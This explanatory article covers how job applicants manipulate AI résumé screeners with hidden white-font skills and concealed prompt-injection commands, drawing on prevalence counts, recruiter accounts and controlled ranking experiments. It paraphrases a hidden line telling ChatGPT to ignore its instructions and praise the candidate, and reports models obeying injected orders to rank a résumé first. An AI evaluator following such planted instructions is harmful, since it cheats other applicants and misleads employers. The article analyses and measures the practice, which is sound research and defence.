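# How job applicants, students, researchers and employees manipulate the AI systems that evaluate them

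## How AI evaluators read a submission and what counts as manipulation

An AI evaluator is software that scores, ranks, filters or reviews a person's work or conduct, alone or as an aid to a human. Employers use evaluators on job applications and current staff, schools use them on essays, and some reviewers of research papers rely on them too. The deployer is the employer, school or publisher that uses the evaluator, as distinct from the company that built it. Some people try to influence their results by hiding words in a file, rewriting an honest application to suit the software, or finding out what a monitoring program counts and producing more of it.

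People can steer the AI that evaluates them because it depends on material they supply. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that this reverses the usual relation of trust between an assessor and what is being assessed. Hiring shows the mechanics most plainly, since an applicant controls every part of the file and a screening system processes it in several distinct stages.

### One résumé, from upload to shortlist

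Suppose someone applying for a job as a data analyst uploads a PDF résumé. It goes into an applicant tracking system (ATS), the software employers use to store, search and filter applications. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes what usually happens next. The system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. A high score may lead to an interview with the hiring manager, while a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter has seen the application.

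Employers reject some applicants even earlier, with opening yes-or-no questions about such things as the legal right to work in the country. ICO's *Key findings* calls these "kill questions". They enforce a fixed rule and don't involve reading the résumé.

Reading a submission begins with text extraction. A PDF records which characters go where on the page, and in what font, size and colour. A viewer program uses this information to draw the page, while an extraction program collects the characters and passes them on as plain text, usually ignoring how they would look.

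The system then parses the text, sorting it into fields. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching system at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that uses a large language model (LLM) for this step. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that reads its instructions and the material to be judged as one stream of words. The LLM breaks each résumé into role, skills, expertise, education and domains, and translates it into English where necessary. It treats the job description similarly, and also extracts a separate string of keywords from it, consisting of occupation names, certification codes and machine names.

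Matching then compares the two. In older systems a recruiter composed a search out of mandatory and optional terms, and a résumé either contained a term or did not. Such a search misses the applicant who wrote "street lighting maintenance" when the job description has "installation of public lighting networks". Newer systems add a comparison of meaning. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and two texts with similar content get lists that point in nearly the same direction. ManpowerGroup's system ranks candidates by keywords and by meaning and merges the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion, in which each candidate's score is

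1 / (k + keyword rank) + 1 / (k + meaning rank)

where k is a constant, commonly 60. An invented example shows what keywords are worth here. The data analyst stands 50th by keywords and 10th by meaning, which gives 1/110 + 1/70, or about 0.023. A rival who stands 15th on both has 2/75, about 0.027, and is ahead. If a few more matching terms lift the analyst to 5th by keywords, and nothing else changes, the score becomes 1/65 + 1/70, about 0.030, and the analyst passes the rival. Further filters remove people who live too far away, are unavailable or lack a required certificate.

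In other systems, an LLM makes the judgement itself. In the experiments of *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), a single input contains the recruiter's instructions, the job posting and the raw text of ten résumés. The model ranks the résumés from 1 to 10, without ties, and justifies each placement in two or three sentences.

A person reviews the candidates last, but may not get far down the list. One company in the ICO's material receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 posts. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator frequently saw evidence of this kind, though its sample was small and self-selected.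 According to ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, just over 30 employers talked to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools supported decisions rather than made them, but the score often determines whose application gets read at all.

### Two weak points

Hidden text is text that software extracts from a document but a human reader cannot see on the page. For example, a recruiter cannot see letters that are the same colour as the page or too small to notice, but an extraction program processes them like any other text.

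Software that doesn't use LLMs has the same weakness. A keyword search for "SQL" finds the word in white letters as readily as in black ones, because the search runs on extracted text, which has no colour. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) exploited the gap between displayed and extracted text against three kinds of service, years before anyone screened documents with chatbots. It misled the software that assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences, got copied text past the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and planted pages in the indexes of Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo under keywords unrelated to what a visitor would see. All these services could have used optical character recognition (OCR) to read an image of the page, as a person does, but they avoided it because it takes more computing.

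Hidden text also has innocent uses. *Showing What is Hidden* (Dunham, 2026) explains that OCR software commonly lays an invisible copy of the words over the image of a scanned document so that readers can search it. A résumé scanned from paper may therefore contain a complete layer of hidden text that only repeats the visible words, with a few recognition errors.

The other weak point, unique to LLMs, is that the model receives no division between its instructions and the material it evaluates. A deployer who wants an LLM to score a résumé writes an instruction, adds the résumé, and sends both as one piece of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem in which a visitor types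 database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which is data. LLMs have no equivalent, and David C argues that there may never be a complete cure, only measures that make the confusion rarer or less harmful. A model won't necessarily obey a stray order in a résumé, but nothing in its construction guarantees that it will ignore one.

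Prompt injection exploits this. The term dates from 2022 and means placing text in material given to an LLM so that the model does what whoever wrote the text wants instead of its assigned task. A harmless example is a line in a recipe that makes a translation program write a poem about soup instead of translating the recipe.

### Orders, added material and open adaptation

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways applicants use hidden text. In instruction injection, the applicant hides an instruction about what the evaluator should conclude, such as a request to rank them first. In data injection, the applicant gives no instruction but hides material that the evaluator counts in their favour, such as the names of three programming tools in white letters under the skills section.

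Zhang and colleagues class both orders to the model and data injection, such as adding a hidden skill, as prompt injection. The label fits data injection only loosely, since a model that counts a hidden skill is still doing its assigned task, but on doctored material. An order works only if the system includes an LLM and the order reaches it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that parsing often discards a crude plea to be hired because it belongs in no field, while a hidden skill goes into the skills field and on to the keyword match. They did not test this on working systems. Applicants hide orders because a recruiter might open the file, but an order in ordinary black type would reach the model just as well.

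Visible adaptation means changing what one openly writes, says or does because a machine will judge it. In a typical example, the University of Georgia's careers advice *Beating the Robots* recommends that applicants write both "CNA" and the full name of the nursing-assistant certificate, because they cannot know which one the software looks for.

Anyone who counts manipulated documents or tries to catch them needs two further measures, because either one alone would give a false picture of a detector. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really contain manipulation. Recall is the share of manipulated documents that the detector flags. Zhang and colleagues ran existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden insertions. PromptArmor had a precision of 58 percent and a recall of 7 percent, which means it flagged 12 files, 7 of them correctly. DataSentinel found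 87 of the 100, but its precision was below 1 percent because it flagged nearly every file, including honest ones.

Inserted text can also be present without affecting the result. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the inserted text raised the score or rank. To measure it, a researcher has to compare the results for the same résumé with and without the insertion. Barach, for example, counts an attempt as a success if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, the model obeys the inserted instruction, or the model moves the applicant into the most favourable class.

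### From white-font keywords to commands

White fonting, the oldest of these tricks, came from the web, where publishers put white keywords on white pages to rank higher in search results. Applicant tracking systems spread with online applications in the mid-1990s, according to Oklahoma State University's *ATS-Applicant Tracking System*, and the résumé writer Freddie Rohner says in iHire's *Ask a Resume Writer* that applicants have looked for ways round them ever since. Zhang and colleagues found concealed skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019, before LLM screening was common. When the Washington Post reported on white fonting in 2023, Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023) still described it as a trick against simple pattern matching. By the end of 2024, applicants were reviving it for use against AI screening, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's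 *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack* (2024). Chatbots had meanwhile made a new kind of hidden text possible, whole sentences addressed to the machine, but these remain a minority. About 1 percent of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined held hidden insertions, and more than nine in ten of those insertions contained no instructions.

### From tailoring to deception

Two tests help to sort what applicants do. Would a human reader see it? And is it true?

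| Step | Example | Would a human see it? | Is it true? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear formatting | Plain headings that a parser can recognise | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Tailored wording | The job posting's own term for a skill the applicant has | Yes | Yes | Accepted; careers offices teach it |
| Keyword stuffing | A long block of every term in the posting | Yes | Sometimes | Disputed |
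| Hidden skills | A list of tools in white letters | No | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Hidden commands | A concealed request for a high rating | No | Does not apply | Security researchers class it as an attack |
| False claims | A degree the applicant never earned | Yes | No | Deception |

The order is rough because the tests measure different things. A hidden list of real skills fails the visibility test but passes the truth test, and an openly stated lie does the reverse.

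Whether keyword stuffing counts as manipulation is disputed because nobody can say exactly where tailoring a résumé stops. Oklahoma State University tells students to include "all possible keywords pertaining to the job", and the University of Georgia recommends industry jargon even when the posting does not contain it. Following this advice is deceptive only when applicants list skills they don't have.

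People disagree more sharply about skills listed in hidden text. Zhang and colleagues treat deliberate concealment of hiring-related content as manipulation, whether or not the applicant has the skills. Human resources professionals cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez warn that hiding skills can put an applicant on a company's blacklist. But many people feel that the filters are themselves unreasonable. A reader of Schneier's blog defended white fonting as useful when a posting "requires" five years' experience in a technology that is two years old. That is a fair complaint about the posting but a weak defence of the method, since a claim to those five years is false whether it is visible or hidden. Applicants who do have the skills could satisfy the same keyword search by listing them visibly, whereas hiding them keeps the recruiter from questioning them.

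The truth test does not apply to hidden commands, because an order is neither true nor false. Hidden commands are objectionable because they try to replace the evaluator's judgement and give it nothing to judge. False claims, at the other end of the range, need no software. Barach treats visible fabrications as a problem of truthfulness and excludes them from the study of injection. For detection, this is the right place to draw the line, because comparing the page with the extracted text will expose a skill listed in hidden text but not an invented degree in plain view, which only a check with the university will find.

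## Hidden text in résumés

In 2025 Louis Taylor, who works for the British technology recruiting firm SPG Resourcing, was reviewing applications for an engineering job. He turned all the text of one résumé black, revealing a hidden line at the bottom that told ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and report that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. The applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, had taken the idea from TikTok that July. Taylor rang him about it and remembers the conversation as "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". Oliver did not get the job. Both men's accounts appear in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of a New York Times story.

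Recruiters at Applifting, a software company in Prague, also found a hidden command only because they had reformatted a CV, according to Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026). Paul Lee, chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance post, as People Matters reports from a Business Insider story. MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) describes white text in 2.25-point type that also included an instruction not to mention the message, presumably because a recruiter might read the software's summary. One applicant to the staffing company ManpowerGroup put more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo.

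Such stories cannot show how common the practice is, because they include only the text somebody noticed. Measuring its prevalence requires searching many résumés, including those nobody suspected.

### What 196,682 résumés contained

Zhang and colleagues made the first large-scale count of hidden text in résumés. They used two collections from hireEZ, a recruiting software company whose chief executive, Steven Jiang, co-wrote the paper. Names and contact details had been removed from the résumés. The Applicant Match collection, named after the hireEZ product that compares applicants with a job, holds 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025. The ATS collection holds 113,405 résumés from several applicant tracking systems and covers July 2019 to December 2025.

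The detector looked for text too small or too faint to see, and an LLM then judged whether someone had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, 993 of them in Applicant Match (1.19 percent) and 1,037 in the ATS collection (0.91 percent). Zhang and colleagues call these rates conservative lower bounds, but the true rates could be higher or lower. They estimate that about 14 percent of the flags are false alarms, which would reduce the overall rate to about 0.9 percent. They also checked 100 résumés for missed cases and found none, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 3 percent, which is higher than the rate they were measuring.

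Instruction injection, which tries to give the machine orders, made up only 9.5 percent of the flagged résumés in Applicant Match and 4.3 percent in the ATS collection. That is roughly 140 résumés in all, or about one in every 1,400 that the researchers examined. The other flagged résumés used data injection.

The most common kind of data injection was a hidden list of skills and tools. Other applicants hid descriptions of work experience, a professional certificate, or requirements copied word for word from the job posting, and some combined several of these. About 60 percent of the hidden commands combined techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its task and then dictating a verdict. About 28 percent only asked the model to hire the applicant. A few only told the model to ignore the screening task, or imitated a notice that the candidate had already passed to the next stage.

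All the commands Zhang and colleagues found were in ordinary language that anyone could type. Security researchers have developed attacks in which a program searches for a string of characters that steers one particular model. These strings often look like gibberish to a person, and Zhang and colleagues found none of them.

One suspected reason that hidden skills far outnumbered commands is that parsing discards crude pleas. Another, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that hidden skills are more reliable. A hidden claim to ten years of Python experience can raise a candidate's apparent qualifications whether the software matches keywords or uses an LLM, while a command works only on an LLM with a particular weakness. This is a good reason to prefer hidden skills, but applicants may not have it in mind, since they cannot see which software they face or compare results. Habit may explain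 the preference just as well, since applicants were hiding keywords in white font long before chatbots existed.

### Which applicants had hidden text

Differences between groups were small. Résumés from people with master's degrees contained hidden text slightly more often than those from people with bachelor's degrees (1.26 versus 1.07 percent in Applicant Match, and 1.14 versus 0.95 percent in the ATS collection). PhD holders had the lowest rate, under 0.6 percent in both, but this is based on only 12 flagged résumés.

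Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates of hidden text, and managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues link this to the competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive moves. The data on years of experience give little support to the explanation about first jobs. Candidates with up to two years' experience had rates close to the average, and the highest rate in Applicant Match, 1.40 percent, was among people with 15 to 20 years. In the ATS collection, the rate hardly varied with experience.

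Résumés from Asia and Europe were flagged at higher rates than those from North America in both collections (1.29 and 1.23 percent against 1.01 percent in Applicant Match). This could reflect local job markets, application customs, or the kind of person who applies abroad. Technology had by far the most flagged résumés, 279 in one collection and 180 in the other, mainly because it had so many applicants, and its rate was near the average. Marketing and project management had somewhat above-average rates in both collections. Real estate and entertainment had still higher rates, but these are based on 13 or fewer flagged résumés.

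The group differences don't help an employer judge an individual. Even among people with 15 to 20 years' experience, the detector found no hidden text in more than 98% of résumés. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the differences to screen anyone.

### A peak in 2024

The rate in the ATS collection stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It jumped to about 1.2 percent in both halves of 2024, then fell back to 0.67 percent by the second half of 2025. The rate in Applicant Match, which begins in July 2024, fell from around 1.5 percent to around 1.0 percent by late 2025.

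Chance is unlikely to explain the rise and fall. If the ATS résumés were spread evenly over the 13 half-years, each half-year would have about 8,700, and the number flagged would have dropped from about 105 (1.2 percent) to 58 (0.67 percent). A change in the mix of employers or job boards supplying the résumés could still have contributed.

The paper's abstract, however, says that prevalence has "increased noticeably" over the past one to two years. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's announcement of the study, says that the trend is accelerating quickly and that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Two of the paper's authors work at Duke.

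Those are the dates of the Applicant Match collection, in which the rate fell by about a third. The sevenfold rise must therefore be in the number of résumés with hidden text, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés in the system that month. For the number to rise sevenfold while the rate fell to two-thirds of its starting level, the total must have grown about tenfold:

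7 ÷ (1.0 / 1.5) = 10.5

HireEZ was handling many more résumés than at the start, but a smaller share of them contained hidden text. That means more work for the people who check the files, but it is not evidence that the practice is spreading among applicants. The abstract's wording fits the jump from 2023 to 2024 but not the next 18 months.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump to growing public awareness of prompt injection after incidents such as the odd behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. They attribute the later fall to applicants' fear of getting caught, but they tested neither explanation. TikTok is at least as plausible a cause of the jump. According to *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025), white fonting spread there in 2024 after the creator Cami Petyn said she had succeeded by pasting the job description into her résumé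 in small white type. Nearly all the hidden text in the study was of this kind, so a video about hidden keywords fits the data better than news about Bing's chatbot.

Hidden commands may have become more common in 2025 even though hireEZ's overall rate fell that year. Recruiters, companies and applicants told the New York Times that the chatbot trick took off in 2025. Commands are such a small part of the total that they could multiply without raising the overall rate. Their larger share in the more recent collection also suggests an increase, though Zhang and colleagues did not chart commands separately over time.

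### Why other counts range from 0.01 to 41 percent

Several companies have published their own figures on hidden text in résumés. Augey, Levy and Akdemir, at the job board Indeed, searched real résumés for prompt injections while building a detector (*RAPIDS*, 2026). ManpowerGroup gave its figure to the New York Times and qualified it in an interview for *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025). Greenhouse, whose hiring software processes some 300 million applications a year, has one figure from the résumés on its platform and another from a survey, which it published in *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). hireEZ (2025) reported internal tests when it launched a detector called ResumeSense.

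| Figure | Source of the count | What it covers | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.01% | Augey and colleagues | Inserted commands | Résumés at Indeed |
| About 1% | Zhang and colleagues | Hidden text that looks intended to sway screening | 196,682 résumés from hireEZ |
| 1% | Greenhouse's platform | "Résumé hacks", including AI prompts | Résumés reviewed in the first half of 2025 |
| 3–5% | hireEZ | "Hidden or misleading content" | Résumés in internal tests |
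| About 10% | ManpowerGroup | Hidden text | Résumés scanned by one AI system |
| 41% | Greenhouse's survey | People who say they have used hidden text | 1,200 US job seekers |

Indeed's figure excludes hidden skills, which make up most of hireEZ's 1 percent. Hidden commands alone appeared in about 0.11 percent of hireEZ's Applicant Match résumés and 0.04 percent of its ATS collection, which is still 4 to 11 times Indeed's rate. However, the applicants differ, and Augey and colleagues offer their figure only as a lower bound, partly because it is hard to tell whether a short plea to be hired is an order to a machine or a sincere appeal to a person. Even at 0.01 percent, a platform that processes millions of résumés a day would receive hundreds of hidden commands in that time.

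ManpowerGroup reports finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10 percent of those it scans with AI, which implies about a million scans. Max Leaming, the company's head of data science, told Dodds that the 10 percent applied to résumés scanned with a new system called Sophie, and that the rate for all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". A count of hidden text also includes innocent cases, such as the invisible layer in a scanned document, unless someone filters them out, as hireEZ's detector tries to do. How much of the gap these cases explain depends on what ManpowerGroup counts, and its résumés also come from different applicants.

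hireEZ's figure of 3 to 5 percent shows how much the definition matters, because the same company supplied the study's data. "Misleading" content could include much that is plainly visible. The study is also the better guide because hireEZ published its figure in an advertisement for a product that finds such content.

Greenhouse's figure of 41 percent is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It counts people rather than documents, so someone who has hidden text once counts the same as someone who always does, but this difference alone cannot explain the gap. If 41 percent of applicants used hidden text and everyone sent the same number of applications, a rate of 1 percent of résumés would mean that those applicants hid text in only one of every 41 résumés they sent. People who add a hidden line to their résumé are more likely to keep sending that version. Many respondents may have interpreted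 the question loosely. The survey described prompt injections as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters, and someone who had asked a chatbot to work a posting's keywords into a résumé might well have said yes.

The survey's results by occupation also differ from hireEZ's résumé data. Paoli (2025), in *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*, reports that the practice was most common in information technology, at 65 percent, followed by banking or finance at 54 percent. In hireEZ's data, technology was close to the average. Of the survey respondents who had not done so, 52 percent were considering it, so the survey is better evidence of how willing people are to try such things than of how many résumés contain hidden text.

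In the same survey, 22 percent of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. This result is easier to reconcile with low rates, because many managers could have encountered the trick even if few applicants use it. If 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who receives 100 résumés has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one that does.

### Whether it worked, and who put it there

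Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text got anyone an interview. Their résumé data did not include employers' decisions, and they avoided experimenting on working systems because this might harm real applicants. Neil Gong, a co-author, says in Kingery's article that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study has no evidence for or against this.

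The remaining evidence is testimony, and the most detailed account comes from a recent graduate who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. She sent her ordinary résumé to about 60 employers and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more jobs, and got six interviews and eventually a job as a behavioural technician. If all 90 applications had the same chance of leading to an interview, a split this uneven would occur by luck only about once in 200 times. But thousands of people hide text in their résumés, so a few will get results like hers by luck, and those people are more likely to talk about it. She also sent the two batches at different times and to different employers.

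Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, uploaded a résumé to Indeed with a recommendation hidden in it and received five interview invitations within days. A Reddit user who also used a hidden prompt reported getting an interview in under 24 hours and two more that week. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) says it is unclear whether the hidden prompts led to these interviews.

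Recruiters mostly say the trick fails. Leaming thinks its odds of working were reasonable two years earlier but had become "incredibly slim" by 2025. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds he could not think of one legitimate applicant tracking system it would work on. He says few employers simply ask a chatbot whether a candidate is good; employers' systems look for evidence of particular skills, and a person still reads the résumé afterwards. Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director at the property company Terra Vista, points out in People Matters that recruiters often review applications in batches and stop when they have enough suitable people, so a manipulated résumé may never be reviewed.

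These are sensible reasons for doubt, but recruiters can't easily know how often hidden text succeeds because they see only the cases someone catches. ManpowerGroup discovered some commands only after they had got through, including one to rank a candidate called Adrian first.

The study also does not establish whether the applicants knew about the text. Tianlong Chen, another co-author, says that some may have used a template that already contained it, so the researchers do not assume bad intent. Leaming suspects that recruiters or résumé services sometimes add it, since some of them earn money when an application succeeds. A hidden list that matches a job posting is good evidence that somebody wanted to influence the screening, but weaker evidence that the applicant did.

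### The dispute between applicants and recruiters

Applicants who admit to hiding text usually defend it as a response to employers' own practices. Oliver saw nothing wrong with it, because recruiters were using AI and no person was reviewing his application: "You just need that first chance." Razak argued that if agencies may use AI on CVs, he may too. This defence draws on a complaint that software rejects people without explanation. Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the human resources software company Lattice, said that many candidates see hiring as a "black box" and that their experiments did not entirely surprise her. Dodds found Reddit users who said that a tracking system had wrongly rejected them, and that a person had later admitted the mistake and invited them to an interview.

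Recruiters' own answers give the complaint some support. In Greenhouse's survey, 25 percent of US recruiters had no confidence in their AI systems, and 8 percent had no idea what the algorithms prioritise. Only 21 percent were very confident that the systems were not rejecting qualified people. The recruiter Deepali Vyas, whose column MATR excerpts, does not blame the candidates and thinks employers have built systems that reward people for knowing how to talk to machines instead of for being able to do the job.

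Peditto replies that AI rejecting people for arbitrary reasons is mostly a myth, and that most of the disappointment comes from too many applicants for too few jobs. If 500 people apply and 10 percent of them are good, the employer still has 50 good résumés and will not interview all 50. Rumage adds that in most cases a recruiter has to click to send a rejection, and that automatic rejections typically follow a wrong answer to a fixed question.

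Both sides are partly right. Removing the software would not create more interviews. But an applicant ranked low on a list can lose out without being formally rejected, even if the recruiter is free to open every file. The British regulator's evidence of managers who only glance at the lowest-rated candidates suggests that this happens.

A legitimate complaint about screening does not justify hidden text. If it works, the text moves one applicant up a ranking and pushes down others who faced the same software and did not cheat. Lee had this concern, and was also troubled that the text came from someone applying for a compliance post, where integrity is much of the job. Jana Procházková, Applifting's human resources director, encourages candidates to use AI as a productivity tool and accepts that many write their CVs with it, but considers gaming the screening software "something different".

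The consequences depend on who finds the text. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the e-commerce company Commercetools, comes across it almost every week and rejects the candidate. At least one recruiter rejected Razak for it. Peditto says the recruiters he has talked to almost always reject such candidates. Taylor knows managers who consider the trick deceitful and others who consider it a sign of original thinking. In the Czech Republic, Ondřej Šebela, who heads the recruitment company Talentiq, expects recruiters to look more closely when the AI gives a high score to a CV that doesn't deserve it. Leaming refuses to call any of it malicious and considers catching it part of the job.

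Applicants can rarely know which response they will get. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, says very few companies have policies on how they or job seekers use AI in recruiting. Automatic rejection is the riskiest response because it also punishes people whose template or agency added the text and those whom a detector flagged by mistake. Taylor's phone call to Oliver took more time, but it gave the applicant a chance to explain.

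## Whether hidden text improves a ranking, and what happens when many use it

Stories from applicants and recruiters cannot establish whether hidden text works. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Preet Baxi and three colleagues tested the effect of inserted text under controlled conditions. They also varied how many competing candidates used it, which matters because only one candidate can rank first.

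### One added sentence among ten résumés

The experiment used a real job posting for an IT support specialist with at least five years' experience. Baxi and colleagues built ten synthetic résumés from one template. In the first test, all ten candidates were equally qualified, with exactly five years' experience each. An LLM ranked them from 1 to 10, then ranked them again after the researchers added one sentence to one résumé.

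The sentence had a descriptive version, which praised the candidate in general terms, and an instructive version, which told the model to rank the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. Neither mentioned a new skill or qualification. The two ranking models were GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2025. The researchers ran 100 rounds, shuffling the résumés each time and placing the sentence at random near the top or the bottom.

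They measured the success rate, which is how often the sentence raised a résumé's rank at all, and the rank gain, which is the rank without the sentence minus the rank with it. A résumé that moves from 7th to 3rd gains four places.

| Model | Sentence | Average rank gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 4.2 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 4.1 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.6 | 7.4% |
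| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 2.4 | 59.7% |

The DeepSeek results are close to the maximum possible. The published percentages imply that the test added the sentence to each of the ten résumés in turn. The average starting rank was therefore 5.5, so the average gain could not exceed 4.5 places. The success rate could not exceed 90 percent, because a résumé that is already first cannot rise. With the descriptive sentence, résumés rose an average of 4.16 places to an average rank of 1.34, so they usually finished first.

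Praise was much less effective on GPT-4o-mini, though the reported figures are hard to reconcile. It raised the résumé's rank in only 7.4 percent of trials, yet the average gain was 0.64 places. To produce that average, the résumés that rose must have climbed at least 8.6 places on average, out of a possible nine. Either the praise usually did nothing and occasionally lifted a résumé from the bottom to the top, or one of the two figures is wrong. The command had a clearer effect, moving the average résumé from position 5.5 to about 3.1.

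With DeepSeek, empty praise worked as well as a direct order. One likely reason is that the résumés were so alike that the model had almost nothing else to rank them by. Baxi and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence, such as a remark about a hobby, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of praise from the effect of being different from the other résumés. They repeated the test with ten candidates who all had ten years' experience and found the same pattern.

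### When the other candidates are better

In the second test, five candidates had ten years' experience and five had only five. One candidate at a time again received the sentence.

| Model | Sentence | Gain, 10 years' experience | Gain, 5 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.1 | 0.0 |
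| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The more experienced candidates gained less, partly because they started near the top. For the less experienced ones, the wording now made a large difference. With DeepSeek, praise raised their ranking in 41 percent of trials, while an order did so in 93 percent. Praise can apparently decide between equally experienced candidates, but an order is much better at overcoming a real difference in experience.

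Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is weaker on average in a mixed pool, but "occasionally" lets a weaker candidate overtake a stronger one. "Occasionally" understates the effect of orders under DeepSeek, which moved the less experienced candidate who used them up 6.5 places on average. The five less experienced candidates had an average starting rank of 8 at worst, if they always filled the bottom five places. The injecting candidate therefore finished at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. "Occasionally" fits GPT-4o-mini better, where an order raised the less experienced candidates in 46 percent of trials.

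### Three interviews for ten equal candidates

Baxi and colleagues then let several candidates inject the sentence at once. They ran 30 rounds instead of 100 because the number of combinations grows quickly, with 252 ways to choose five injectors out of ten. Among equal candidates, the advantage under DeepSeek shrank steadily as more of them injected the sentence, and the success rate approached zero when about eight of the ten did. Under GPT-4o-mini, orders followed the same pattern, but praise had little effect however many candidates used it. In the mixed pool, where only candidates from one experience group injected at a time, gains also fell as more of the group did so.

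Some of this decline is unavoidable. Ten ranks always add up to 55, so if everybody injects, the average gain has to be zero. Even if the sentence worked perfectly and put all injectors above all abstainers, the average gain for *k* injectors would be only

(10 − k) / 2

which is 4.5 places for one injector, 2.5 for five and 1 for eight.

Competition for places explains only part of the collapse. If the sentence had still worked perfectly when eight of the ten candidates used it, about two-thirds of those eight should have passed at least one of the two who didn't, assuming the model otherwise kept the candidates in the same order. The success rate was near zero, which suggests that the sentence lost most of its influence once nearly every résumé contained it.

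Suppose ten equally qualified applicants compete for three interviews, which go to the top three in DeepSeek's ranking. If nobody injects hidden text, each has a 30 percent chance of getting an interview.

Now one candidate adds the descriptive sentence and finishes, on average, at 1.34. Missing the top three means finishing at least three places below first, so this can have happened in at most 0.34 ÷ 3, or 11 percent, of trials. The candidate who added the sentence therefore has at least an 89 percent chance of an interview. The other nine share the remaining places, and their chances fall to about 23 percent each. Their résumés have not changed, and they have no way of knowing why their chances fell.

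| Who injects | Injector's chance | Abstainer's chance | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 30% | Assumption that equal candidates have equal chances |
| One candidate | At least 89% | 22–23% | Calculated from the measured rank gain |
| Nine, and the sentence still works perfectly | 33% | 0% | Assumed |
| Nine, and the sentence no longer has any effect | 30% | 30% | Assumed, but closer to the measured collapse |
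| Everybody | 30% | – | Assumption that equal candidates have equal chances |

If the sentence always worked, each candidate would do better by injecting it, whatever the others did. All ten would then inject it and end up with the same 30 percent chance they started with, plus the risk of rejection if someone noticed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The measured collapse makes the dilemma less severe, because the last few candidates who don't inject the sentence lose little by leaving it out.

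Real applicant pools are much closer to the case of a single injector. If 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text, a pool of ten will include at least one such résumé about 10 percent of the time, and two or more less than half a percent of the time. Hidden text is therefore too rare for competition among injectors to deter its use. The comparison is approximate because Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden text in real résumés mostly lists qualifications, unlike the sentences Baxi and colleagues tested.

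Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) prove more generally, in *Strategic Ranking*, that applicants' effort can leave their chances of admission unchanged. In their model, a school has a fixed number of places and ranks applicants by a score that depends on both skill and effort. The same effort is equally burdensome for everyone but gives a more skilled applicant a higher score. If a less skilled applicant finds it worthwhile to reach a certain score, a more skilled one will find it worthwhile to reach at least that score, so effort doesn't change their order. Hidden text can change the order because a weak candidate can use it as easily as a strong one, and under DeepSeek it lifted a weak candidate past strong ones.

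The same paper examines a partial remedy, adding some randomness to the selection. In the interview example, the employer could draw three names from the top six. An injector who reached the top would then have a 50 percent chance of selection instead of at least 89 percent, and so less to gain from injecting. The employer loses nothing by this if the candidates are equally good, but otherwise the draw will sometimes pass over the best person. Liu and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their model, where randomness relieves the pressure on applicants but the school admits people with lower scores.

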